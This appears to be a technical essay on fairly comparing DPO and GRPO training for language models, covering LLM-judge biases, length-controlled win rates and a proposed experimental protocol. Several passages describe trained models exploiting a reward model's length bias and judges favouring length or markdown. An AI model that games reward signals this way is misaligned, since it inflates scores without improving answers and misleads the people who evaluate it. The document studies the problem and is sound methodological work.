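Lanchantin and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each math problem from every model they tested. If they kept those answers, they could draw pass@k curves up to $k = 50$ for offline DPO, online DPO and GRPO without more training. Their entropy measurements suggest that offline DPO might make up some of its 4.4-point deficit to GRPO on Math500 as $k$ grows, while online DPO and GRPO stay close together.

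## Can LLM judges and reward models favor one method?

LLM judges can favor one method by enough to change the winner. In Lanchantin and colleagues' chat experiments, online DPO scored about 5 points higher than GRPO on the Arena-Hard benchmark with one judge and about 4 points lower with another. Reward models can add to the problem because online training pushes a model toward whatever the reward model scores highly, including long responses, and the judge may favor the same traits.

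### How a judge's choices become a score

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions that represent what users ask a chatbot. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, respond to each one. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, reads the two responses in random order and gives the probability that the tested model's response is better. The average of these probabilities is the win rate, so a model that matches the baseline scores 50%.

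Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built Arena-Hard from questions that people had asked on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous models. It has 500 prompts, mostly technical problems, and its baseline is an older version of GPT-4. The LLM judge first writes its own answer, then compares the tested model's response with the baseline's on a five-point scale, from strongly preferring one to strongly preferring the other. It rates each pair in both orders, and a Bradley–Terry model converts the 1,000 ratings into a win rate against the baseline.

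Strong verdicts count for more than slight ones, so a judge's severity affects the score. Suppose a strong verdict counts three times as much as a slight one, and a model wins 60 comparisons slightly and loses 40. The model scores 60% if the judge calls the losses slight, but 33% if it calls them strong. Arena, the organization behind Chatbot Arena, found that two judges differed in this way. Claude 3 Opus seldom gave strong verdicts and was lenient about small errors in code and math, while GPT-4 Turbo penalized the same errors heavily.

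### What judges reward besides quality

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured the biases of five judges using pairs of responses that deserved a tie. In the length pairs, one response was about 2.8 times as long as the other but added no facts. In the style pairs, both responses had the same content, but one used markdown (formatting such as headings, bold text and bullet lists) and the other was plain prose. Each score below is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer or formatted response, minus the share in which it chose the other.

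| Judge | Preference for length | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

With only 50 length pairs, these scores can have standard errors of up to 0.14, so Claude's apparent preference for short responses may be chance. The judges' preference for markdown is much clearer. People might also prefer markdown because it is easier to read, so two annotators compared 30 of the style pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

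Newer judges have different biases from older ones. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested two judges from 2024 and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They counted the verdicts that changed when they altered a prompt, then subtracted the number that changed when they sent the same prompt again. By this measure, swapping the order of the responses changed 37 and 21 of every 100 verdicts for the two older judges, but at most 6 for each newer judge. AlpacaEval randomizes the order and Arena-Hard uses both orders, so even with an older judge, this bias should add little to a gap between DPO and GRPO.

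Length and tone still affect judges' verdicts. All five newer judges tended to judge the better response less favorably when the researchers padded it, whereas the older GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padding. On questions with a known better response, padding and emotional rewrites lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy from 94% to 77%. Part of that drop may reflect sound judgment, because the rewrites may have made some responses less clear and nobody checked them by hand for this study.

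Judges can also favor their own writing. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) found that Mistral Large won 32.7% of its comparisons when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge and 45.5% when it judged itself. Mistral Large also gave three other models higher win rates than GPT-4 Turbo did, but by only 4 to 10 points, and the ranking stayed the same. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports the same tendency in judges that read images as well as text.

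A judge's bias toward its own style should benefit DPO and GRPO models about equally if they start from the same model and learn from their own responses. But offline DPO could gain an advantage if its preferred responses come from another model in the judge's family, because training on them could teach the judge's style.

### Correcting for length

The length-controlled win rate estimates how often the tested model would win if its responses were as long as the baseline's. Dubois and colleagues predict the judge's preference on instruction $x$ with a logistic regression:

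$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\left( \theta + \phi \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta L}{\text{std}(\Delta L)}\right) + \psi\,\gamma_x \right)$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the length of the tested model's response minus the length of the baseline's, $\theta$ is the model's general strength, $\phi$ is the effect of length, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction, which $\psi$ scales for the tested model. The tanh function flattens out, so making a very long response even longer changes little. The calculation has three steps.

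1. Fit the regression to every model on the leaderboard to estimate the difficulty of each instruction.
2. Keep those difficulties fixed and fit $\theta$, $\phi$ and $\psi$ to the judge's preferences for the tested model.
3. Set the length term to zero, predict the probability of a win on each instruction, and average the predictions.

If $\theta$ is 0.2, $\phi$ is 1 and the difficulty term is zero, the regression predicts that the tested model has a 72% chance of winning on an instruction where its response is one standard deviation longer. Without the length term, the prediction falls to 55%.

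To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues asked models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible.

| Model | Win rate: concise | Normal | Detailed | Length-controlled: concise | Normal | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 18.3% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.7% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

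The length correction worked almost perfectly for Mixtral, but Claude 2.1 could still gain 12 points by giving detailed responses instead of concise ones. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) raised the length-controlled win rate of a DPO-trained Llama model from 23% to 29% by changing only the requested length.

The method is also weak when a model writes longer responses to every prompt. If all its responses are 400 to 600 tokens longer than the baseline's, with a standard deviation of 50, the tanh term is almost exactly 1 for every prompt. The regression then can't separate the effect of length from general strength. It attributes the advantage to strength first because of a penalty on $\phi$, which Dubois and colleagues added to stop developers from gaming the metric by truncating their model's weak responses. Such truncation raised a win rate of 3.7% to a length-controlled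 25.9% without the penalty and 12.2% with it. A model whose responses are all longer may therefore keep much of the advantage that the correction is supposed to remove.

The regression also can't separate padding from useful detail. If longer responses win because they are more complete, it removes some of that real advantage. It doesn't adjust for markdown, tone or a judge's preference for its own writing, although researchers could add terms for them.

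Li and colleagues added such terms to Arena-Hard as an optional style control, which adjusts for length, headings, bold text and lists. Asking Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for more detail raised its ordinary score from 44.5 to 53.5, but with style control the detailed version scored 39.8, slightly below the normal version's 41.7. The correction can also be too large. Asking for markdown raised the ordinary score by only 0.4 points but lowered the style-controlled score by 6.8.

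### Why the bias may not cancel

A biased judge can still compare two methods fairly if its bias helps both equally. If the judge favors longer responses, the two trained models must write responses of similar length. Suppose a judge adds 2 points for every 100 extra tokens, and responses average 350 tokens after offline DPO and 500 after online DPO. The judge then gives online DPO an average advantage of 3 points for length alone.

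Training with a reward model can easily create such a difference. Suppose a reward model's score depends on quality and length, with length counting half as much as quality, and the two are unrelated. Among eight responses to a prompt, the highest-scoring one will on average be about 1.3 standard deviations longer than the lowest-scoring one. If the standard deviation is 100 tokens and a DPO trainer pairs these two responses, the preferred one will usually be longer, and the average difference will be almost 130 tokens.

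Offline DPO also trains the model to write longer responses if a reward model that favors length labels its pairs, but those pairs never change. In online training, the model's responses are already somewhat longer by the next round, and the longest of them tend to win again. Length can keep growing until the KL penalty, the length limit or the end of training stops it. If the judge also favors length, the extra length raises the online method's score without making its responses better.

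It is harder to predict whether online DPO or GRPO drifts further. GRPO uses the size of the scores, so even small preferences of the reward model affect its update. Lukassen and colleagues found that small preferences can be common in decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of text. For four kinds of cue, including tone and order, the typical model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of prompts without changing its choice. They warn that such shifts would matter if the probability were used as a training reward. But DPO can also exaggerate a preference by choosing the two extremes, as in the example above.

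The bias could also work against online training. If the reward model gives higher scores to long responses and the judge penalizes padding, as the 2026 judges did, the online model will score too low.

### Two judges, two winners

Lanchantin and colleagues trained their chat models with a reward model called Athene-RM-8B. For DPO, they paired the responses it scored highest and lowest. They then tested every model with two judges, GPT-4-1106 (a version of GPT-4 Turbo) and GPT-4o. The AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled.

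| Training | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4-1106 | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o | Arena-Hard, GPT-4-1106 | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO, s = 1 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

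On Arena-Hard, online DPO leads GRPO by 5.1 points when GPT-4-1106 is the judge and trails it by 3.9 when GPT-4o is. The two methods' 95% confidence intervals don't overlap under either judge. A different training seed might have changed which method was ahead, but it can't explain the reversal, because both judges scored the same two trained models. The paper concludes that online DPO did slightly better than GRPO, which matches three of the four results. In one of those three, AlpacaEval with GPT-4o, online DPO's 3.7-point lead is only 1.8 times its standard error.

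The measured benefit of fresh data also depends on the judge. On Arena-Hard, online DPO beats offline DPO by 21.8 points with GPT-4-1106 as the judge, but by only 12.2 with GPT-4o. The gain from semi-online DPO (s = 10) over offline DPO shrinks from 21.1 points to 4.8. GRPO's lead over offline DPO hardly changes, at 16.7 points with GPT-4-1106 and 16.1 with GPT-4o. The finding that GRPO beats offline DPO on chat is therefore much more reliable than any ranking of GRPO against online DPO.

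The reversal could be due to differences in how the judges score style. In the Arena-Hard experiment, GPT-4 Turbo gave Llama higher scores for extra detail, whereas Soumik found that length and markdown had almost no effect on GPT-4o's judgments. If online DPO's responses were longer or more heavily formatted than GRPO's, GPT-4-1106, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, might have scored them higher for it and GPT-4o might not. But GPT-4o could also have been better at spotting errors in technical answers, or have penalized one kind of error more heavily. Counting tokens, headings and lists in the saved responses would test the first explanation. The results table doesn't give response lengths or specify whether the Arena-Hard scores use style control.

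Lanchantin and colleagues noticed that responses generally grew longer during online and semi-online chat training, which they attribute to models exploiting the reward model's length bias. They considered using a less biased reward model or adding a length penalty to the loss, but for simplicity they kept the checkpoint with the highest length-normalized reward on 470 separate prompts. This treats all the methods alike and avoids picking a checkpoint just because its responses are the longest. However, it can choose only among the checkpoints that training produced, and it still relies on the same reward model, so it can't detect any other bias in the reward model that the trained model learned to exploit.

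Another comparison in the paper suggests that the judges were rewarding something narrower than general ability. With GPT-4o as the judge, the 8B model trained with online DPO scored 62.8 on AlpacaEval, while Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 43.5. The larger model led on Arena-Hard, by 56.4 to 50.4, and on Math500, by 67.2% to 35.0%. The small model may give more pleasant answers to simple requests, but we would also expect a 19-point lead over a model nine times its size if training had taught it to produce answers that LLM judges score highly.

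### Checking the judge against people

The usual evidence for LLM judges, that they rank models much as people do, comes from models of very different strength. That evidence doesn't show that a judge can rank two versions of the same 8B model that differ by a few points. Length control raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98, and Li and colleagues report 98.6% agreement between Arena-Hard and human rankings when both use style control.

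Judges agree with people much less often about single comparisons. On 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, the chat test that Sinha and colleagues scored with a single judge, Soumik's five judges matched the human verdict 58% to 66% of the time with a simple prompt. Ties counted as a separate verdict, which makes agreement harder. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, reaching 71% when it reasoned through a list of criteria and saw each pair of answers in both orders. Errors at this rate average out over many prompts if they fall equally on both methods, but more prompts won't correct for errors that favor one method.

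Using several judges helps only if their errors differ. Li and colleagues found that combining GPT-4 Turbo with Gemini 1.5 Pro produced a ranking closer to the human one than either judge produced alone. But Lukassen and colleagues found that the 2026 judges and the decision models changed their verdicts on largely the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.95. Agreement between two judges is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

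The most direct check is to have people compare DPO and GRPO responses side by side without knowing which is which. Lanchantin and colleagues used only LLM judges for chat quality, so it is unknown which of their two judges people would agree with. If people preferred one model's responses 60% of the time, a study would need about 195 comparisons, not counting ties, for an 80% chance of a significant result. At 55%, it would need about 780. The annotators in *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* compared a GRPO model only with its starting model.

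Refusals need a separate test. Arena-Hard consists mostly of technical problems, so a model that had started to refuse harmless questions about medicine or crime could score almost as well as before. Running XSTest and a set of dangerous requests on both trained models would reveal this. A refusal is also easier to recognize than a better essay, so a judge's preferences would affect the result less.

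Tests with checkable answers can be another safeguard, and they need no raters. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained a model for chat with online DPO, its AlpacaEval score with GPT-4o as the judge nearly doubled, but its AMC23 score fell from 23.7% to 15.0% and its Math500 score also fell. They ran this check only for online DPO. Testing the GRPO chat model on the same math problems would show whether its math scores also fell as its chat scores rose.

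## What would a fair comparison require?

A fair comparison of DPO and GRPO would train models with each loss on the same prompts and rewards, with data of several ages, equal tuning, and enough repeated runs to tell a real difference from chance. For small models, this would take roughly 3,000 GPU-hours, or about 300 in a reduced version. No published comparison meets all these requirements.

### The protocol

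1. Decide whether the question is about losses or whole recipes, because that determines what has to be equal. The other items are for comparing losses.
2. Train with each loss offline, at s = 10 and at s = 1, because fresher data can account for most of an apparent gap between losses.
3. Refresh the reference model on the same schedule wherever both methods use one, because a new reference model can help as much as new responses.
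4. Use the same prompts and the same reward, including any reward for format, so that neither model gets information the other lacks.
5. Give each loss the same number of tuning trials on problems outside the test, because a shared learning rate may suit only one of them.
6. Plot scores against compute, because one method may improve faster while the other ends up higher.
7. Use at least two model families and two sizes, because some models improve even with random rewards, and the winner may change with size.
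8. Set the number of training seeds with a power calculation, because a handful of runs can miss a gap of several points.
9. Repeat the online runs with random rewards, or random labels for DPO, to see how much of each gain depends on a correct signal.
10. Test on problems released after all the training data were collected, because memorized answers could favor either method.
11. Report pass@k at several values of k, because the winner at one attempt may lose at 100.
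12. Fix the rule for choosing a temperature before seeing any test scores, because models respond differently to the same temperature.
13. For open-ended responses, use two judges from different companies and have people compare about 200 pairs, because LLM judges can disagree about the winner.
14. Publish the plan before training, because nearly every item above leaves a choice that could change the result.

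### A study that followed most of these rules

*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of GRPO in this way. It did not include DPO, but its methods would also apply to a comparison that did.

The researchers first tested whether GRPO improves when it gives separate credit to each part of a solution. To score a part, they had the model write several continuations from that point and counted how many reached the right answer. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, this version led ordinary GRPO by 1.5 points after the same number of updates. But 91% of its generated tokens went into continuations. It trailed by 14.3 points when both versions had generated the same number of tokens, and by 7.8 points after equal training time.

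A comparison of DPO and GRPO should report scores by both generated tokens and GPU-hours. Offline DPO generates nothing during training, so an equal-token rule would not limit how long it trains unless the count includes the tokens used to write its stored pairs. GPU-hours avoid that problem but depend on the hardware and software.

Singh and colleagues also scored each model at the first test after its budget ran out, so no method could benefit from a checkpoint that happened to score well. This rule would penalize offline DPO if it peaked early and then overfitted its preference pairs, so a fair comparison would have to tune the number of epochs too.

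They also tested whether it helps to train on prompts that the model is expected to solve about half the time. This raised accuracy by 1.7 points on Qwen3-0.6B. Selecting prompts this way also went through the supply three times as fast, which might have helped by itself, but a control that picked randomly from the same candidates did not reproduce the gain. Doubling the learning rate of ordinary GRPO did, to within 0.03 points. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the same doubling lowered accuracy by about three points, which is a good reason to tune each model separately.

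### How many runs?

Two losses, three synchronization intervals, two model families, two model sizes and five seeds make 120 training runs. Each run contributes to several comparisons, so five seeds are less limiting than they may seem. The table gives the smallest gap that the study would have an 80% chance of detecting if training runs varied by 2.27 points, the larger of the two estimates for DPO in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*.

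| Question | Runs compared | Smallest detectable gap |
|---|---|---|
| Which loss is better on average? | 60 and 60 | 1.2 points |
| Which loss is better with online training? | 20 and 20 | 2.0 points |
| Does going from offline to online help one loss more? | Four sets of 20 | 2.8 points |
| Which loss is better for one model at one interval? | 5 and 5 | 4.0 points |

With the smaller estimate of 0.75 points, all these gaps would be a third as large. The study should also report each model separately, because averages can hide opposite results. If GRPO won by 4 points on one family and lost by 4 on the other, the average gap would be zero. Testing two families is enough to detect such a conflict, but estimating how often it occurs would take more.

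To claim that two methods tie, researchers have to choose a margin in advance and show that the true gap probably lies inside it. Failing to find a significant gap isn't enough. Singh and colleagues usually used a margin of 2 points and tested separately whether the gap was above −2 and whether it was below +2. With 20 online runs per loss and a standard deviation of 2.27 points, the measured gap would have to be under about 0.8 points to pass both tests. Lanchantin and colleagues couldn't have tested whether their 0.6-point difference between online DPO and GRPO was a tie, because they didn't repeat the training.

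More seeds don't make up for too few test questions. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Singh and colleagues found that prompt selection gave a significant gain across seeds. When they also accounted for the choice of their 200 test problems, the gain could not be distinguished from zero. They then scored the models on 1,543 other problems, where the gain was 0.8 points and remained significant after accounting for both the seeds and the choice of problems.

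### What it would cost

A GRPO run on a 1.5B model used 2.8 GPU-hours in Li's study. If compute rises in proportion to model size, a 7B run would take about 13 GPU-hours. The estimates below use these figures for every run and assume half the runs are at each size.

| Part of the study | Runs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 120 | 950 |
| Tuning, with nine trials for each of the 24 combinations | 216 | 1,700 |
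| Random-reward controls for online training | 40 | 320 |
| Total | 376 | About 3,000 |

Tuning would take more compute than the comparison itself. The total overestimates the compute needed for the offline runs and underestimates it for models that write long solutions. Reliable benchmarking of reinforcement learning seems feasible for small models and short answers, although Hochlehnert and colleagues mention that some researchers consider it computationally infeasible. Singh and colleagues completed 1,668 runs in 1,468 GPU-hours by using models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. But a study of this size couldn't estimate either method's ceiling. Khatri and colleagues left out 1,500 GPU-hours before fitting their curves. If each of the 120 main runs lasted that long, the main comparison alone would take 180,000 GPU-hours.

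A reduced version could train three combinations: offline DPO, online DPO and online GRPO. Training each on two model families, at one size of about 1.5B parameters and with five seeds, would take 30 runs. Nine tuning trials for each combination and family would add 54, and random-reward controls for the two online methods would add 20. The 104 runs would take about 290 GPU-hours, not much more than the 235 that Li used.

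This version would still separate the effect of fresher data on DPO from the effect of changing the loss. It couldn't show whether the winner depends on size, whether old data hurt GRPO more than DPO, or whether semi-online training is good enough. It would also probably miss gaps between the losses smaller than 2.8 points. Researchers who need to save more should reduce the number of seeds before they reduce tuning. Error bars show readers the uncertainty that comes from using fewer seeds, but unequal tuning can put the wrong method ahead without any visible sign.

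### Predictions made before the runs

In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) preregistered experiments with both DPO and GRPO, recording their hypotheses and analysis before the results existed. They trained Qwen2.5 models to propose engine designs that had to be feasible to build and close to a target mass, with a separate score for each requirement. Adding the two scores let feasibility dominate, so they tested other ways of combining them. For DPO, they ranked feasible designs ahead of infeasible ones and then compared mass. For GRPO, they used a reward in which extra feasibility soon stopped adding to the total.

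They registered their predictions for the 7B DPO runs and the 1.5B GRPO runs on September 15, 2026, before the runs started. The table lists the main predictions.

| Method | Prediction | Result | Held? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | The new ranking multiplies the success rate by 1.3 to 2.3 | 1.79 | Yes |
| DPO | It lowers the share of feasible designs on every seed | It did | Yes |
| DPO | In every run, the feasibility score ranks successful designs above infeasible ones at least 93% of the time | 91.9% in one run | No |
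| GRPO | With the simple sum, 8% to 18% of designs succeed | 8.6% | Yes |
| GRPO | The new reward raises pass@16 by at least 10 points | 4.7 points | No |
| GRPO | With the new reward, at least 20% of designs succeed | 8.9% | No |

Cieślak and Łubiński kept every run and every threshold, and they describe the GRPO result as modest. The new reward did raise pass@16 for GRPO, so without the registered thresholds they could have reported that it helped there too. The missed thresholds show that it helped much less than they expected. They also label later experiments as unregistered, including a 7B follow-up that turned out well.

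None of these predictions compares DPO with GRPO, and the study's results don't allow a fair comparison either. At 1.5B, with the same way of combining the scores, 18.0% of designs succeeded after DPO and 8.9% after GRPO. But DPO used five times the learning rate, about 1,500 updates instead of 1,000, and pairs picked from 16 stored designs per task. Preregistration keeps researchers from changing their predictions after seeing the results, but it doesn't remove confounds that were already in the plan.

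Before one DPO experiment, Cieślak and Łubiński also decided which results would support which conclusion. Their numerical predictions were all too low, but the rule still led to a clear conclusion. A comparison of DPO and GRPO could use an equally simple rule. If online DPO is equivalent to GRPO within 2 points on all four models, the loss hardly matters for that task. If one loss leads by more than 2 points on all four and the pooled lead is significant, the loss matters. Any other result is inconclusive.

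### Existing reporting standards

The checklist for papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, includes questions about whether a paper explains how its hyperparameters were chosen and whether it reports error bars for its main claims. Under the guidelines, papers should also state which source of variation the error bars capture. Researchers can meet all these requirements without treating two methods equally, and a "yes" on the checklist is not always well supported. *RedRFT* (2025) answers yes to the error-bar question and reports error bars in all its experiments. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models with Intrinsic Exploration* (2025) also answers yes, but its only justification is that it shows average performance over multiple runs, which doesn't tell readers how much the results varied.

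*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) sets stricter rules for DPO experiments. It treats the training seed as the unit of analysis, because testing one trained model on a thousand prompts still measures only that model. In an example from Kirouane and Petrocheilos, three runs of the same recipe differed by almost 8 points on a 1,000-question test, though the usual error bar was 3.4 points either way.

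*Evaluator Ensembles* also requires the compared runs to match in preference pairs, DPO steps, generated tokens and judge queries, unless the researchers report a separate comparison adjusted for cost. Only the token and query requirements apply to GRPO, because it has no preference pairs and uses more responses in each step than DPO. If online DPO and GRPO both sample eight responses to every prompt and score them all, they use the same number of judge queries and roughly the same number of tokens.

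Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend evaluating finished models at least ten times on small tests and using the same hardware and software for every model. The developers of the models they retested had used at least five different evaluation programs. Verma labels every number in his book with the strength of the evidence and a path to the record of the run. Such labels would have helped readers of several studies discussed earlier, where the reward or the number of repeated runs is unclear.

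Li's software, OXRL, comes closest to a shared standard for training. It keeps the data pipeline, optimizer and statistical tests the same for every method, and researchers can add a method by writing only its loss function. It already includes online DPO, so others could run the comparison that Li left out. But they would need to change the study's rule of using the same learning rate for every method.

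### Objections to controlled comparison

**Offline GRPO has no agreed definition.** To correct fully for old data, a trainer would have to weight each response by how much its probability has changed since it was sampled. But if each token in a 400-token response has become 1% more likely, the whole response gets a weight of more than 50, and a few such responses would dominate the batch. Correcting each token separately avoids this but is only an approximation. Liu and colleagues' offline result therefore applies to their version of GRPO, with its wide clipping range, and another version might do better or worse.

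This is a good reason to interpret the offline GRPO runs cautiously, or to leave them out, as in the reduced version. It doesn't affect the comparison of the two losses under online training. At s = 10, the model has had little time to change, so the approximation should matter much less.

**Equal tuning depends on the search space.** Two methods can have the same number of trials but very different chances of finding a good setting. *Why Sample What You Can Enumerate?* (2026), a study of models that choose tools for genomics questions, used DPO and GRPO as baselines. DPO collapsed at all three values of β that the study reports. GRPO ran with a setting copied from earlier work, and four other GRPO configurations scored between 43.9% and 45.6%. If an unsuitable learning rate caused DPO's collapse, trying more values of β would not have helped.

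Researchers can't remove this problem, but they can make it visible. They can start each method's hyperparameter search from ranges that have worked for that method before, extend a range when the best value is at its edge, and publish the score of every trial. Readers could then work out how each method would have done with fewer trials.

Another option is to tune only one method. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, using 27 runs to tune the fine-tuning baseline and none to tune GRPO, so poor tuning of the baseline can't easily explain a GRPO win. The same design would work for DPO and GRPO, but only if the untuned method wins. Even the "untuned" method may have benefited from earlier tuning, since *Is it RL or Data?* took its GRPO recipe from another paper, where it may already have been tuned.

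Developers choose whole training recipes rather than losses alone, but the best recipe may change when generation gets cheaper or better preference data appear. If developers know how much of a recipe's gain came from fresh data and how much from the loss, they can predict how a cheaper version would perform. The same runs can be used to compare recipes and to separate these two effects if researchers record what each run costs. The runs also include recipes that the usual comparison leaves out, such as semi-online DPO, which did as well as online DPO on math in Lanchantin and colleagues' study.

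### Published comparisons against the protocol

Of the studies in the table, Liu and colleagues come closest to separating the effect of the loss from the effect of the data's age, and Spangher and colleagues come closest to tuning the methods equally, but neither study did both. Li trained both methods with three seeds each at 1.5B parameters but did not test online DPO. None of the seven studies seems to have included a random-reward control.

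| Study | Losses tested at several data ages? | Same prompts and reward? | Tuning | Families and sizes compared | Another important gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohammadi and colleagues | No | No | Same learning rate for both | 1 family, 4 sizes | One training run per method and size; 200 test questions |
| Zeng and Huang | No | No | Three GRPO configurations, one for DPO | 1 family, 1 size | GRPO reused the fine-tuning data |
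| Sinha and colleagues | No | No, different versions of one dataset | One learning rate per method | 3 families, 3B to 4B | One judge |
| Li | No | Same source of problems, different signal | Same learning rate for all methods | 1 family, 2 sizes | Test problems probably leaked into pretraining |
| Lanchantin and colleagues | DPO only | Yes | Three group sizes tried for GRPO | 1 family, 1 size | Apparently no repeated training |
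| Liu and colleagues | Yes, old and fresh | Yes | Settings differed between old and fresh data | 1 family, 1 size | GRPO limited to two responses per prompt |
| Spangher and colleagues | No, online only | Yes | Equal budgets | 1 family, 1 size | Best learning rate at the edge of the range |
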